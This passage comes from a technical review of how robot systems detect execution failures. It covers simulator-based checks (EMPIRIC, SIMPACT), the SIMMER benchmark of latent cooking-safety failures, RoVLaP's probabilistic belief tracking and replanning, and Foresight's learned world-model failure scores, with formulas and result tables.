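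Their remedy, which resembles EOCV, was to ask the checker to describe good behavior before it saw the run. This raised the share of failures it detected by up to 25 percentage points. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool and is controlled by a learned policy, without a language-model planner. The arm completed 24% of trials without a checker, 16% with an ordinary checker and 32% with one that wrote its description first. This suggests that stating an expectation in advance helps even if the same model judges the result.

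Measurements can also give the checker evidence independent of the model's reading of the image. In *RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes five actions, then chooses among them. Ordinary code calculates where each action would move the gripper and how far that is from the points measured on nearby objects. The model chooses without seeing the reasoning behind the proposals, and it must penalize any proposal whose claims contradict the measurements. On a physical robot, this raised the success rate from 20.8% to 75.0%, and the choosing step accounted for only 15 to 16% of the system's cost. The check takes place before the action, so it can't detect a slip afterwards. At least one proposal must also identify the object correctly. If the model mistakes a tomato for an apple in all five, the code will measure the distance to the tomato correctly and the robot will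 still pick up the wrong object.

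## EMPIRIC and SIMMER: predicting outcomes by simulation

The expected outcomes in VLM-DEWM and EOCV are statements that a language model can write without calculating the physics. For example, it can write that two glued blocks will rise together without working out whether the glue has dried. A simulator calculates the outcome from the objects' shapes and weights and the forces on them. A robot can run its plan in the simulator first and reject steps that fail there, and it can compare each real step with the simulated one. Both uses depend on how well the simulator matches the world, because its errors can cause false alarms and missed faults.

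### A simulator that the agent extends

A standard physics engine can predict how a block moves when a gripper lifts it, but it has no rule for glue, so it will predict that a second block glued to the first stays on the table. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds such missing rules itself. The agent is a language model, Claude Opus 5, with tools for writing and running code. It experiments with the objects, writes code for whatever the engine leaves out, and plans with the extended simulator. For glue, the code can track how long two blocks have touched and join them after a set curing time.

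No camera image shows how long two blocks have been in contact. Two pairs of blocks can look identical although only one pair has bonded, so the program has to work out the contact time from past observations and actions.

The agent doesn't know the curing time either, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value. To plan, the system takes K random draws from the belief. Each draw is a complete guess, with values for the unknown parameters, the position of every object, and hidden quantities such as whether the glue has cured. The system simulates the plan once for each draw, and the estimated chance of success is

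P(success) = (number of draws in which the plan succeeds) / K.

Suppose K is 5 and the drawn curing times are 12, 16, 20, 26 and 34 seconds. If the robot has held the blocks together for 30 seconds, the glue has cured in four of the five draws, so the estimated chance of lifting them successfully is 80%. Waiting another five seconds would raise it to 100%.

### Counting the draws

The agent can list the predicates that should hold after each skill. In our example, lifting block a should leave Attached(a, b) true. The agent also writes the test for this predicate. Suppose the test counts the blocks as attached if the gap between them is at most 10 mm.

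After the lift, the system updates its belief about where the blocks are and applies the test to each of the K draws. The predicate counts as unmet if it holds on fewer than half of them. The draws differ because the position readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 5 mm in the block task.

| What happened | Gap in each of five draws (mm) | Attached(a, b) holds on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
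| The blocks rose together | 1, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 4 of 5 | Continue |
| The joint opened slightly | 6, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2 of 5 | Stop |
| Block b stayed on the table | 94, 97, 101, 103, 106 | 0 of 5 | Stop |

Liang and colleagues use 16 draws in simulation, so the robot stops at seven or fewer. For an object at rest, the system averages up to eight readings, which can cut the standard deviation from 5 mm to 5/√8, or 1.8 mm. A single bad reading is then unlikely to cause a false alarm. Averaging helps less just after a lift, when the system has few readings of the blocks' new positions.

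Stopping below one half is the best rule if a false alarm and a missed fault do equal harm. Let p be the probability that the predicate holds, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed fault. Stopping has an expected cost of pF and continuing has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, so the robot should stop when

p < M / (M + F).

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for continuing is 0.5. If a missed fault is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and a robot with 16 draws should stop if 14 or fewer succeed. EMPIRIC uses 0.5 for every action, even those the robot can't undo.

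The check also depends on which quantities the predicate uses. EMPIRIC allows predicates to use the simulator's hidden quantities, so the agent could have defined Attached(a, b) as "the contact time exceeds the curing time". After 30 seconds of contact, this predicate would be true on four of our five draws even if block b were still on the table, and the monitor would miss the failure. The agent's instructions recommend using observable evidence where possible.

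### What a mismatch can mean

If Attached(a, b) is unmet, the robot may have acted badly, the sensors may have misled it, or the simulator may be wrong. Each cause needs a different response:

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The action failed | The robot put the glue on the wrong side of the block | Revise the plan and glue again |
| The observation was wrong | Noise made the gap look larger than it was | Gather more information by looking again |
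| A parameter was wrong | The glue takes 40 seconds to cure, not 20 | Update the belief about the curing time |
| The program was wrong | The joint breaks under a heavy load, and the program has no rule for this | Edit the program |

By default, the plan stops and the agent chooses among these responses. It follows no fixed rule, but it is instructed to start by replaying its recordings in the simulator. If some parameter values reproduce what happened, the agent can update its belief. If none do, the program probably lacks a mechanism. For example, if one joint held after 25 seconds of contact and another came apart after 30, no single curing time explains both. The fitting software sets aside any recording it can't reproduce closely and reports it as a sign of a missing mechanism.

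More information is worth gathering only if it could change what the robot does next. To compare possible experiments, EMPIRIC estimates how much each would reveal about the parameters. If rᵢ is the probability that the predicate will read as true under draw i, the score is

I = H(average of the rᵢ) − average of the H(rᵢ),

where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) measures uncertainty in bits. With our five curing times, holding the blocks together for 40 seconds before lifting scores zero, because every draw predicts that they will bond. Holding them for 18 seconds splits the draws two against three and scores H(0.4), or 0.97 bits, if the reading is noise-free. If the sensor were so poor that every rᵢ was 0.5, the score would be zero again.

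*D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) relies less on the language model's judgment. It runs a simulation of the scene alongside a real two-armed robot and compares measured with predicted motion after each short stretch of movement. The language model can propose a new value for a parameter such as friction or an object's size, but the system accepts it only if replaying the latest movement with that value makes none of the measured errors worse by more than a set tolerance. When the robot was lifting a slice of bread, one revision cut the error in the bread's predicted depth from 22.4 mm to 1.5 mm. A value that passes this test can still be wrong, because errors in two parameters can cancel out.

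EMPIRIC's belief has a similar limit, since it covers uncertainty about the parameters of the current program but not about the program itself. If the code leaves out a mechanism, all 16 draws leave it out too, and they can all produce the same wrong prediction. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the belief's probabilities are accurate.

### EMPIRIC's trials

The main experiments took place in simulation, with a hidden set of rules standing in for the real world. The five kinds of task were toppling dominoes in a chain, gluing blocks into a bridge, releasing balloons so that a box floated at a given height, boiling jugs of water, and steering a ball with fans. Each run had one or two training tasks, which the agent could restart, and a test task, which it couldn't. A run counted as solved only if the agent completed every task within a budget of 20,000 time steps for the bridge, 15,000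 for the balloons and 10,000 for the others. Time steps in the agent's own simulator didn't count toward the budget.

All versions used Claude Opus 5 and the same skills, and each made five runs per kind of task:

| Version | Runs solved (of 25) |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| No simulator supplied | 16 |
| Physics engine and scene supplied, but not EMPIRIC's modelling tools | 14 |
| Agent writes its own simulator without the supplied base | 16 |
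| Correct simulator supplied | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without the fitted belief | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without support for handling uncertainty | 21 |

The last two versions did worst with the balloons, solving two and three of five runs respectively. In all five failures, a balloon burst on the ceiling. In one of them, the agent relied on a simulation that left just 15 mm of clearance, although earlier balloons had risen higher than predicted. Checking after the action can't help in these cases, because the robot can't recapture a released balloon.

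These results show the value of the whole system but not of its monitor, because the baselines lacked several of EMPIRIC's tools and no version removed only the predicate checks. Liang and colleagues don't report false alarms or missed faults. The agent also received each object's shape and approximate position as numbers, so it avoided most of the perception problems that affected DKPrompt and DoReMi. Because of the extra modelling, the median run lasted 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent with no simulator.

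The physical evidence is a single run with a fan and two dominoes. The agent blew at each domino once, and only the lighter one moved. It then had to land the heavier one in a more distant target area. Its simulator predicted that the fan couldn't do this alone, so the agent placed the lighter domino upwind to knock the heavier one over. The heavier domino slid 9.9 cm, compared with a prediction of 10.1 ± 2.3 cm.

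### When simulation and reality differ

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. In the bridge task, EMPIRIC's simulator predicted the wrong position for the lifted beam, but the agent still used the simulator to choose where to put individual blocks. A monitor that compared the beam's exact position with the prediction would have raised a false alarm during a successful run. A monitor can also miss a fault when a plan works in the simulator but fails on the robot.

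*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The system builds a simulator from one colour-and-depth image. Other software reconstructs the objects' shapes, and a VLM guesses physical properties such as mass and friction. The VLM proposes ten sequences of movements, tests each one in the simulator, and uses the results to revise them up to three times. A real arm then carries out the chosen sequence without checking along the way.

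The arm succeeded in 50 of 70 trials across seven tasks. Its success rate ranged from 4 in 10 for leaning a snack box upright to 9 in 10 for bending a rope into a U. The same VLM succeeded in 10 of 70 trials when it had no simulated runs to learn from.

The researchers also compared simulated and real outcomes for 100 sequences in five of the tasks. Half came from the full system and half were the VLM's unrevised proposals. The outcomes matched in 89 cases. The other 11 sequences worked in the simulator but failed on the robot. As a monitor that checks plans in advance, the simulator would therefore have raised no false alarms but missed 11 failures. The full system's half included 35 real successes, so at most 65 sequences failed on the robot, and the simulator missed at least 17% of those failures.

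The system keeps revising until a plan works in the simulator. This makes such misses more likely, since the plan it settles on may work only because of the simulator's errors. *PerceptTwin* cites an old saying among roboticists that simulations are "doomed to succeed" (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026).

Liu and colleagues sort their failed trials into three groups:

- Perception failures came mainly from reconstructing a three-dimensional object from one viewpoint, which leaves its far side to guesswork.
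- Planning failures, the largest group, occurred when the system found no workable sequence even after revising. They were most common with the snack box, which stays upright only within a narrow range of angles.
- Execution failures occurred when a sequence worked in the simulator but the real objects moved differently. In one case, a bowl was slightly out of line and flipped over.

An earlier system, *Prompting with the Future* (Ning, Fang and Ma, 2025), failed in similar ways. It built each simulator from a video of the scene, which took about 20 minutes, and its robot succeeded in 47 of 80 trials. Most of the failures also came from not finding a good action in time. Others occurred when the real gripper dropped an object, which rehearsing in the simulator can't rule out.

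The accuracy of guessed physical properties matters more in some tasks than in others. SIMPACT varied the friction setting for pushing a carton without toppling it, and the success rate was 40% at 0.01, 100% at 0.2, 80% at 0.5 and 1.0, and zero at 10. The VLM's ten guesses all lay between 0.3 and 0.5. This agreement doesn't show that the guesses were right, and SIMPACT doesn't compare them with a measured value. If a monitor used these guesses as its draws, they could all share the same error.

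In two of the tasks, the system could observe the real scene after a failure, update the simulator with the objects' new positions, and plan again, up to three times. Replanning this way, the robot recovered from three of six failures with the snack box and from both failures in a task that involved pushing a bottle around an obstacle.

### SIMMER: failures that break no precondition

A simulator that predicts every movement correctly can still miss a fault if its description of the world is too narrow. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with cooking plans. It uses a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, in which a program updates a list of facts after each step. The program has no physics or camera and always has access to the true state, so the benchmark tests plans but not sensors.

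The program looks for two kinds of failure. An immediate failure breaks an action's precondition, such as slicing a lemon without holding a knife. A latent failure breaks no precondition, so every step appears to work, but the result is wrong or unsafe. Some latent failures are also irreversible. For example, a robot might make a salad after slicing raw chicken:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect on contamination |
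|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Met | The board becomes contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken is safe, but the board is still contaminated |
| Slice lettuce on the same board | Met | The lettuce becomes contaminated |
| Serve the salad | Met | The contamination reaches the plate |

Washing the board after the first step would keep the lettuce from being contaminated, but washing it after the third would be too late. SIMMER tracks contamination as it spreads from object to object. At the end of the plan, it checks for contaminated, raw or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

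Lu and colleagues asked six language models to write plans for 100 recipes. The table shows the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind:

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 45% |
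| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 34% |

These rates depend on the kitchen's rules, which GPT-5.4 drafted and people corrected. For example, eggs start out dirty, so a plan that cracks one without washing it has a latent failure. Shops in the United States sell eggs already washed, however, and a rule that is too strict for a particular kitchen would cause false alarms there.

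Step-by-step feedback reduced immediate failures but increased latent ones. When GPT-5.4 wrote a whole plan at once, it averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures per plan. With ReAct, a method in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result before its next action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 but latent ones rose to 1.98. With Inner Monologue, the system that DoReMi's developers used for comparison, the averages were 0.28 and 1.91. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions during replanning created more chances for contamination. The feedback did not reveal the latent failures because every precondition held.

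A prompt that asks the model for the expected effects and possible hazards of each action before committing to it worked better. GPT-5.4's share of failure-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, and its latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan. The model ran at high reasoning effort with this prompt and at low effort without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The prompt also names hazards that SIMMER checks for, including a shared cutting board.

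Prompting the model only to track state cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. Prompting it only to check safety cut latent failures to 0.55 but left immediate ones at 1.57. State tracking therefore did little for food safety unless the model also considered contamination.

The same applies to a monitor that compares expected and observed states. If neither state has a predicate for contamination, the two will match throughout the salad example, and the monitor can't detect the problem. A test that scored the monitor with the same predicates wouldn't count this as a missed fault, because those predicates can't represent contamination.

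A language model can fill some of these gaps with general knowledge. PerceptTwin builds a simulator from a robot's own map of its surroundings and runs the plan there first. The simulator reports broken preconditions, and a separate language model judges the result from a list of what changed. This feedback raised the plan success of three GPT-5 models by about 39% on average. But if the list only compares the scene before and after the whole plan, it may not show that the chicken and the lettuce were ever on the same board. Gauthier and colleagues also describe running the judge after every skill, which would show each contact but requires more calls to the judge.

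On a real robot, adding a predicate such as contaminated(board) would solve only part of the problem, because the camera can't see bacteria. The robot would have to infer contamination from a record of earlier events, as with the curing time of EMPIRIC's glue. For contamination, that means a record of what touched what, which will be wrong if a VLM mistakes the raw chicken for tofu.

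## RoVLaP: avoiding needless replanning when perception is unsteady

A VLM may classify a fridge as open and then, after the robot steps to one side, as closed. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, point out that a monitor that replans at every such discrepancy can replan constantly. Their system, RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning), keeps a belief about each predicate, updates it with every new image, and replans when the belief no longer supports the plan. The VLM, GPT-4.1, only answers questions, and a separate planning program writes the plans. They tested the system in simulated homes and included a language-model planner only as a comparison.

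### Adding up the evidence

RoVLaP asks the VLM about each predicate, and the VLM can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The system then looks at the probability that the VLM gave to each answer. If "unknown" is the most likely, the reading is 0.5. Otherwise, the reading is

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The system combines this reading with its earlier belief β by adding log-odds:

logit(new β) = logit(old β) + logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

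This is the same as multiplying the odds. A reading of 0.5 has odds of 1, so it changes nothing.

Suppose the robot's belief that the fridge is open is 0.90 (odds of 9), and the next three readings are all 0.30 (odds of 3/7). Suppose also that the plan depends only on this predicate and the robot replans if the belief drops below 0.5. A yes-or-no monitor would treat each reading as a "no".

| Reading | Odds after the reading | Belief | Yes-or-no monitor | Belief-based monitor |
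|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 9 | 0.90 | Continue | Continue |
| 0.30 | 3.86 | 0.79 | Alarm | Continue |
| 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.62 | Alarm | Continue |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 | Alarm | Replan |

If the first low reading was a fluke and the next one is 0.90, the belief recovers to 0.97 and the robot does not stop. But if the door did swing shut before the first reading, the alarm comes two readings late, which is two actions late because RoVLaP takes one image after each action.

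The method gives less protection against a confident mistake by the VLM. A single reading of 0.01 cuts a belief of 0.90 to 0.08. RoVLaP uses the VLM's probabilities without adjusting them. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026), a follow-up two months later, adjusts the probabilities before using them, based on images with known answers.

The robot also changes predicates on purpose when it acts. A system that tracks a belief would normally apply the expected effect of "open the fridge" before looking again, but RoVLaP's published algorithm updates the belief only from images. Suppose the belief that the fridge is open starts at 0.5, and three readings of 0.10 lower it enough for the system to treat the fridge as closed. After the robot opens the fridge, three readings of 0.90 would only bring the belief back to 0.5. The code may handle this,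 but the paper doesn't describe how.

### Planning for several states at once

DKPrompt uses single-state grounding, so if the belief that the robot is holding the apple is 0.60, it rounds this up to "yes" and plans from there. RoVLaP instead makes a plan that works whether or not the robot is holding the apple.

It first calculates the probability of each complete state by multiplying the beliefs about its predicates, which treats them as independent. It rules out impossible states, such as one with the apple in two places. Then it collects states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold θ that the user has chosen. For example, if the belief that the fridge is open is 0.95:

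| Holding the apple? | Fridge open? | Probability | In the set for θ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | No |
| No | No | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 | No |

The planner then looks for a conformant plan, one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. If it can't find one, RoVLaP searches for the highest threshold at which such a plan exists.

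In one simulated task, the robot has to put a book on a shelf. Because of a radio behind the gripper, the VLM misclassifies the robot as already holding the book. With single-state grounding, the robot goes to the shelf and tries to put down a book it doesn't have. With RoVLaP, the robot also tries this, but then fetches the book and puts it on the shelf. In another task, a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, so RoVLaP's plan has the robot open the cabinet before fetching the bowl.

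These plans can include unnecessary steps, and whether such a plan exists depends on how engineers define the actions. In this simulator's planning domain, a robot can "put down" an object it isn't holding, and nothing happens. If holding the book were a precondition, as holding(apple) was in our earlier example, the plan's first step would be invalid in one of the two states.

### Three reasons to replan

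RoVLaP replans in three situations:

- Improbable plan. After each action, the system works out what the states in its set should have become and adds up their probabilities under the latest belief. It replans if the total is below θ.
- Unsafe action. Before each action, it checks that the preconditions hold in every state in the set. This is meant for cases where the VLM was confident at first but wavers as the robot gets closer.
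- Exhausted plan. If the plan ends and the belief that the goal has been met is still below θ, the system plans again from its current belief.

The total in the first trigger is a proxy for the plan's chance of success, but the two can differ. If a book the robot has already shelved slides against another, the set becomes improbable even if the rest of the plan would still work. Shakey's kernels solved this problem by checking only the conditions the plan needed. RoVLaP could do the same by adding up the probability of all states from which the remaining actions would succeed. The mismatch does limited harm because the VLM considers only objects related to the task.

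As published, the second trigger would never fire, because its algorithm checks the preconditions against the set that the planner used, where a conformant plan satisfies them by construction. To detect when the VLM's output wavers, the system would have to rebuild the set from the latest belief before each action. The trigger also can't detect an empty gripper before "put down", since holding the object isn't a precondition.

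Azran and colleagues also prove a bound on safety. In our example, the most likely state has a probability of 0.57. With θ at 0.9, the bound implies that the risk of an unsafe action is at least 33 percentage points higher for a robot that plans from that state alone. However, the proof assumes that the beliefs are accurate and that every plan made for a wrong state is unsafe, although a plan based on a mistake about a spoon can be safe.

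### When the set contains the true state

The main theorem gives a condition under which the true state must be in the set. For each predicate f, take the difference between the belief and the truth, s(f), which is 1 or 0, and add these up:

δ = Σ |β(f) − s(f)|.

If δ is less than θ, the set contains the true state, because the true state has a probability of at least 1 − δ and the states outside the set have a combined probability of at most 1 − θ.

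In the apple example, suppose the fridge is open but the robot isn't holding the apple. Then δ = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, which is below 0.9, so the true state is in the set. The condition becomes harder to meet as predicates are added. With 50 predicates, the average error would have to be below 0.018. The true state can still be in the set when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Even when the condition holds, the plan works only if each action has its expected effects, so the guarantee doesn't cover failures caused by a slip.

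With θ set to 0.9, Azran and Keren found that such sets contained the true state for 93% of images of stacked blocks, 78% of images of groceries on tables, and 86% of scenes from a simulated home. The threshold is therefore only a rough guide to how likely a set is to contain the true state.

The RoVLaP paper also proves that repeated looks will eventually bring the true state into the set if the VLM is "weakly calibrated". A weakly calibrated VLM gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least some margin γ, for every visible predicate in every image. Rounding its probabilities to "yes" or "no" would therefore give the right answer for every visible predicate, although the paper describes the condition as weaker than assuming error-free answers. The condition allows for predicates that are out of view, but it rules out the changing answers that RoVLaP is supposed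 to handle.

The proof also gives the number of looks that is enough:

T > (ln N − ln θ) / (ρ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))),

where N is the number of predicates and ρ is the share of images in which the least visible predicate can be judged. With 50 predicates, θ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and readings that favour the right answer by 0.6 to 0.4 (γ = 0.2), the robot needs 20 looks. Nothing may change in the meantime. In the trials, RoVLaP averaged only 13 actions on the hardest tasks.

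Real VLMs don't meet the condition. Merler and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested were less than 90% accurate at judging whether a container was open, whether an object was within reach, and whether two objects were next to each other.

### Repeated looks and repeated mistakes

Adding log-odds can work with a VLM that makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes vary from one image to the next and the right readings outweigh the wrong ones. But if the VLM repeats the same mistake, the robot becomes more confident in it with each image. If the VLM gives a probability of 0.70 each time that a tomato is an apple, the robot's belief that it is an apple rises from 0.5 to 0.99 after five images and to 0.9998 after ten. The robot then needs ten equally strong readings in the other direction to return to 0.5.

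Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, using software that labels objects in a 3D map by combining many camera images. They did not use a planner, but the most common way of combining the images follows the same rule as RoVLaP. In their example, a model gives a label a probability of 0.51 in each of 50 nearby views, and the rule turns this into 88% confidence even though each view is mostly noise.

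Correcting a model's confidence on single images barely improved calibration in the finished maps. For one model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.124 to 0.114 on single images, but only from 0.451 to 0.450 in the maps of 100 indoor scenes. When the researchers adjusted the model to improve the maps' calibration directly, their gap fell to 0.176. This suggests that testing the answers of RoVLaP's VLM one image at a time would not show whether the accumulated beliefs are reliable.

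Averaging the readings avoids this buildup, because fifty readings of 0.51 still average 0.51. But the robot also doesn't become more certain when different views provide independent evidence, and an average over many readings responds slowly when the apple falls.

Mistakes can also be linked within a single image, for example if poor lighting affects several predicates at once. Azran and Keren simulated this by shifting groups of readings together. With θ at 0.9, the set still contained the true state in 84 to 98% of cases, while the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%. However, the sets were up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. Azran and Keren didn't test mistakes linked across repeated images, and they leave updating beliefs over time to future work.

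### Results in simulated homes

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on the household tasks from Merler and colleagues' ViPlan benchmark. ViPlan normally gives the robot the true values of predicates it can't see, but Azran and colleagues removed this help. They compared RoVLaP with single-state grounding and with a VLM that planned directly from the image and replanned after every action. All three systems used GPT-4.1.

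| | VLM plans directly | Single-state grounding | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simple tasks | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Success, medium tasks | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Success, hard tasks | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, simple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, medium | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First plan valid, hard | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Planner calls per run, simple | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
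| Planner calls per run, medium | 15.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Planner calls per run, hard | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. With those numbers, RoVLaP would have succeeded in 27 of 38 trials and single-state grounding in 9. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference on medium tasks alone (8 successes against 3) could be.

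The benchmark has 25 tasks at each level. The researchers excluded several types of task for all three systems because the conformant planner sometimes hung, returning neither a plan nor a failure. The comparison is therefore fair for the remaining tasks, but only RoVLaP's planner had this problem, and a robot in a real home would have to deal with it.

Single-state grounding called the planner about once every two actions, while RoVLaP called it about once every seven on medium and hard tasks. Not all of the calls RoVLaP avoided were responses to false alarms. With single-state grounding, a robot that has no sign that a bowl is in a cabinet can keep planning to walk to the bowl it can't see, which causes extra calls even if the VLM's answers are steady. The researchers don't report false alarms or missed faults for any of the systems.

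### Better plans or better alarms?

RoVLaP differs from single-state grounding in how it updates its beliefs, how it plans and when it replans, but no experiment tested these changes separately. One useful test would keep the conformant plans but replan at every discrepancy. Another would keep the single-state plans but use RoVLaP's beliefs and replanning triggers.

On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid more often than the other system's, so planning for several states probably helped from the start. On medium and hard tasks, the two systems' first plans were valid equally often, so RoVLaP's advantage must have come later in the run. Only two of its first plans on hard tasks were valid, so at least four of its six successes there must have involved a new plan.

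Single-state grounding had valid first plans in about 7 of 14 medium runs but succeeded in only 3, so at least four runs failed despite starting with a valid plan. Random action failures in the simulator could explain some of these, but RoVLaP faced the same kind of failures with the same number of valid first plans and succeeded in 8 runs. We would expect this difference if false alarms were disrupting good plans, although the numbers are small and the paper doesn't trace the causes.

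In the follow-up study, Azran and Keren found that planning for several states helps even without any of the three triggers. They made each plan from a single image and checked whether it would reach the goal. Planning from a set of states instead of only the most likely one raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% with stacked blocks and from 70.7% to 80.0% with groceries.

They also tested 115 household tasks with two to six relevant facts hidden, each fact starting with a belief of 0.5. Planning from one state succeeded in 72% of these tasks, and planning from a set of states succeeded in 93%. They then revealed one hidden fact and had both systems plan again, which raised the success rates to 80% and 96.5%.

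These gains of 9 to 21 percentage points are smaller than RoVLaP's gains of 36 to 67 points over single-state grounding. The rest of RoVLaP's gains could come from the beliefs and triggers, but the tasks are too different to estimate that contribution by subtracting one set of gains from the other.

Fewer replans also don't necessarily mean less computing. In the 115 household tasks, finding the largest set with a workable plan took an average of 155 seconds and about six planner calls before the hidden fact was revealed. RoVLaP does a similar search when its first attempt finds no plan, and it is unclear whether its reported planner calls include those made during this search.

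### Asking a person, or taking another look

Two years before RoVLaP, Zheng and colleagues used a VLM's probabilities in KnowLoop, their monitor for a physical arm. KnowLoop requests human input when the VLM's uncertainty is too high.

The RoVLaP paper first tested the VLM LLaVA on 142 images, 72 of successful steps and 70 of failures. LLaVA was right 57.5% of the time when asked whether the expected state held, and 66.0% when it first had to describe where the objects were. When it was asked to choose the next step, and any choice other than the planned one counted as a failure alarm, it was right only 29.2% of the time.

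The team compared three measures of uncertainty: the probability of the chosen answer, entropy (which is highest when all answers are equally likely), and the model's own statement of how sure it was. The first two were useful, since accuracy rose when the researchers set aside the answers that were most uncertain by either measure. When asked how sure it was, LLaVA gave a usable number in only 46 to 69% of attempts, and that number was only weakly related to whether its answer was right.

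In the physical trials, RoVLaP used entropy with a threshold of 0.6, and the robot asked a person when the entropy was higher. The paper doesn't give the unit. For a yes-or-no answer, a threshold of 0.6 bits would mean asking whenever the VLM was less than about 85% sure. With natural logarithms, the cutoff would be about 71%.

| Task | GPT-4V alone: success | LLaVA alone: success | KnowLoop: success | LLaVA alone: correct checks | KnowLoop: correct checks by the VLM | Checks passed to a person |
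|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 58% | 78% | 28% |
| Put a phone in a drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 58% | 81% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 26% | 76% | 22% |

KnowLoop's accuracy figures exclude the checks that a person answered, so the improvement suggests that the threshold caught many of the VLM's mistakes. But the person answered about a quarter of the checks, and no trial measured the effect of giving the same amount of help on randomly chosen checks. The VLM was still wrong on about one in five of the checks left to it.

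In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) label each predicate as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. Their planner can include actions whose only purpose is to gather information, such as looking into a cup from above to see whether it is empty. RoVLaP doesn't plan such actions, though its developers hope to add them.

Zhao and colleagues' planner treats every observation as correct. The robot replans whenever an observation contradicts the expected state, so a VLM that kept changing its answer could still cause repeated replanning. The team tested the system in a simulated environment built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. It cleared a drawer with unknown contents in 80% of runs, compared with 10% for the best method that used a language model or VLM as the planner. The team also demonstrated it on a physical Spot robot, which inspected three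 cups and threw away the empty ones.

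## Foresight: failure detection with learned predictions of the scene

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. It doesn't need a list of predicates that describe the scene, as RoVLaP and most of the systems so far do. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to monitor a robot at work and estimate whether the run will fail.

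Foresight monitors a policy rather than a language-model plan. The policies in its tests receive a single instruction, such as "pick up 3 toys", and none of the experiments in this section use a language-model planner to write the steps.

### From camera images to an alarm

The policy proposes a short sequence of movements at a time. Before the robot carries out each sequence, Foresight does the following:

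1. Encode. A world model called V-JEPA 2-AC turns the last eight camera frames into vectors that summarize the scene.
2. Predict. A second part of the model combines these vectors with the proposed movements and predicts a vector of 1,408 numbers for the coming scene. It doesn't draw a picture, so nobody can look at the prediction to see what it shows.
3. Classify. A small network reads all the predicted vectors since the start of the run and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
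4. Compare. If the score reaches the threshold for that point in the run, the system raises an alarm.

The classifier takes the whole sequence as input because the same scene can mean different things at different times. An apple on the table is normal before a grasp, but after a lift it means the grasp failed. On real robots, a version that classified each moment separately did little better than chance.

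To train the classifier, the researchers label each recorded run only as a success or a failure. Every moment of a failed run counts as an example of failure, including moments before anything went wrong. Nobody has to mark when each failure began, but a high score therefore shows only that the run resembles runs that failed.

As in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, the threshold changes during the run. From a separate set of successful runs, Zhang and colleagues calculate the average score μₜ and the spread σₜ at each step t. The threshold is

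δₜ = μₜ + qσₜ,

where conformal prediction sets q so that few successful runs ever cross the line. Suppose q is 3. At a step where successful runs average 0.20 with a spread of 0.05, the threshold is 0.35. During a difficult grasp, where they average 0.40 with a spread of 0.10, it is 0.70. A score of 0.50 would raise an alarm at the first step but not at the second.

Foresight had too few calibration runs to guarantee its lowest false-alarm rates. In two of the three simulated benchmarks, the researchers chose a 2% tolerance, which requires at least 49 successful calibration runs under the rule given earlier. Their data splits would leave only about 25 such runs in one benchmark and 10 in the other.

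### How well Foresight detects failures

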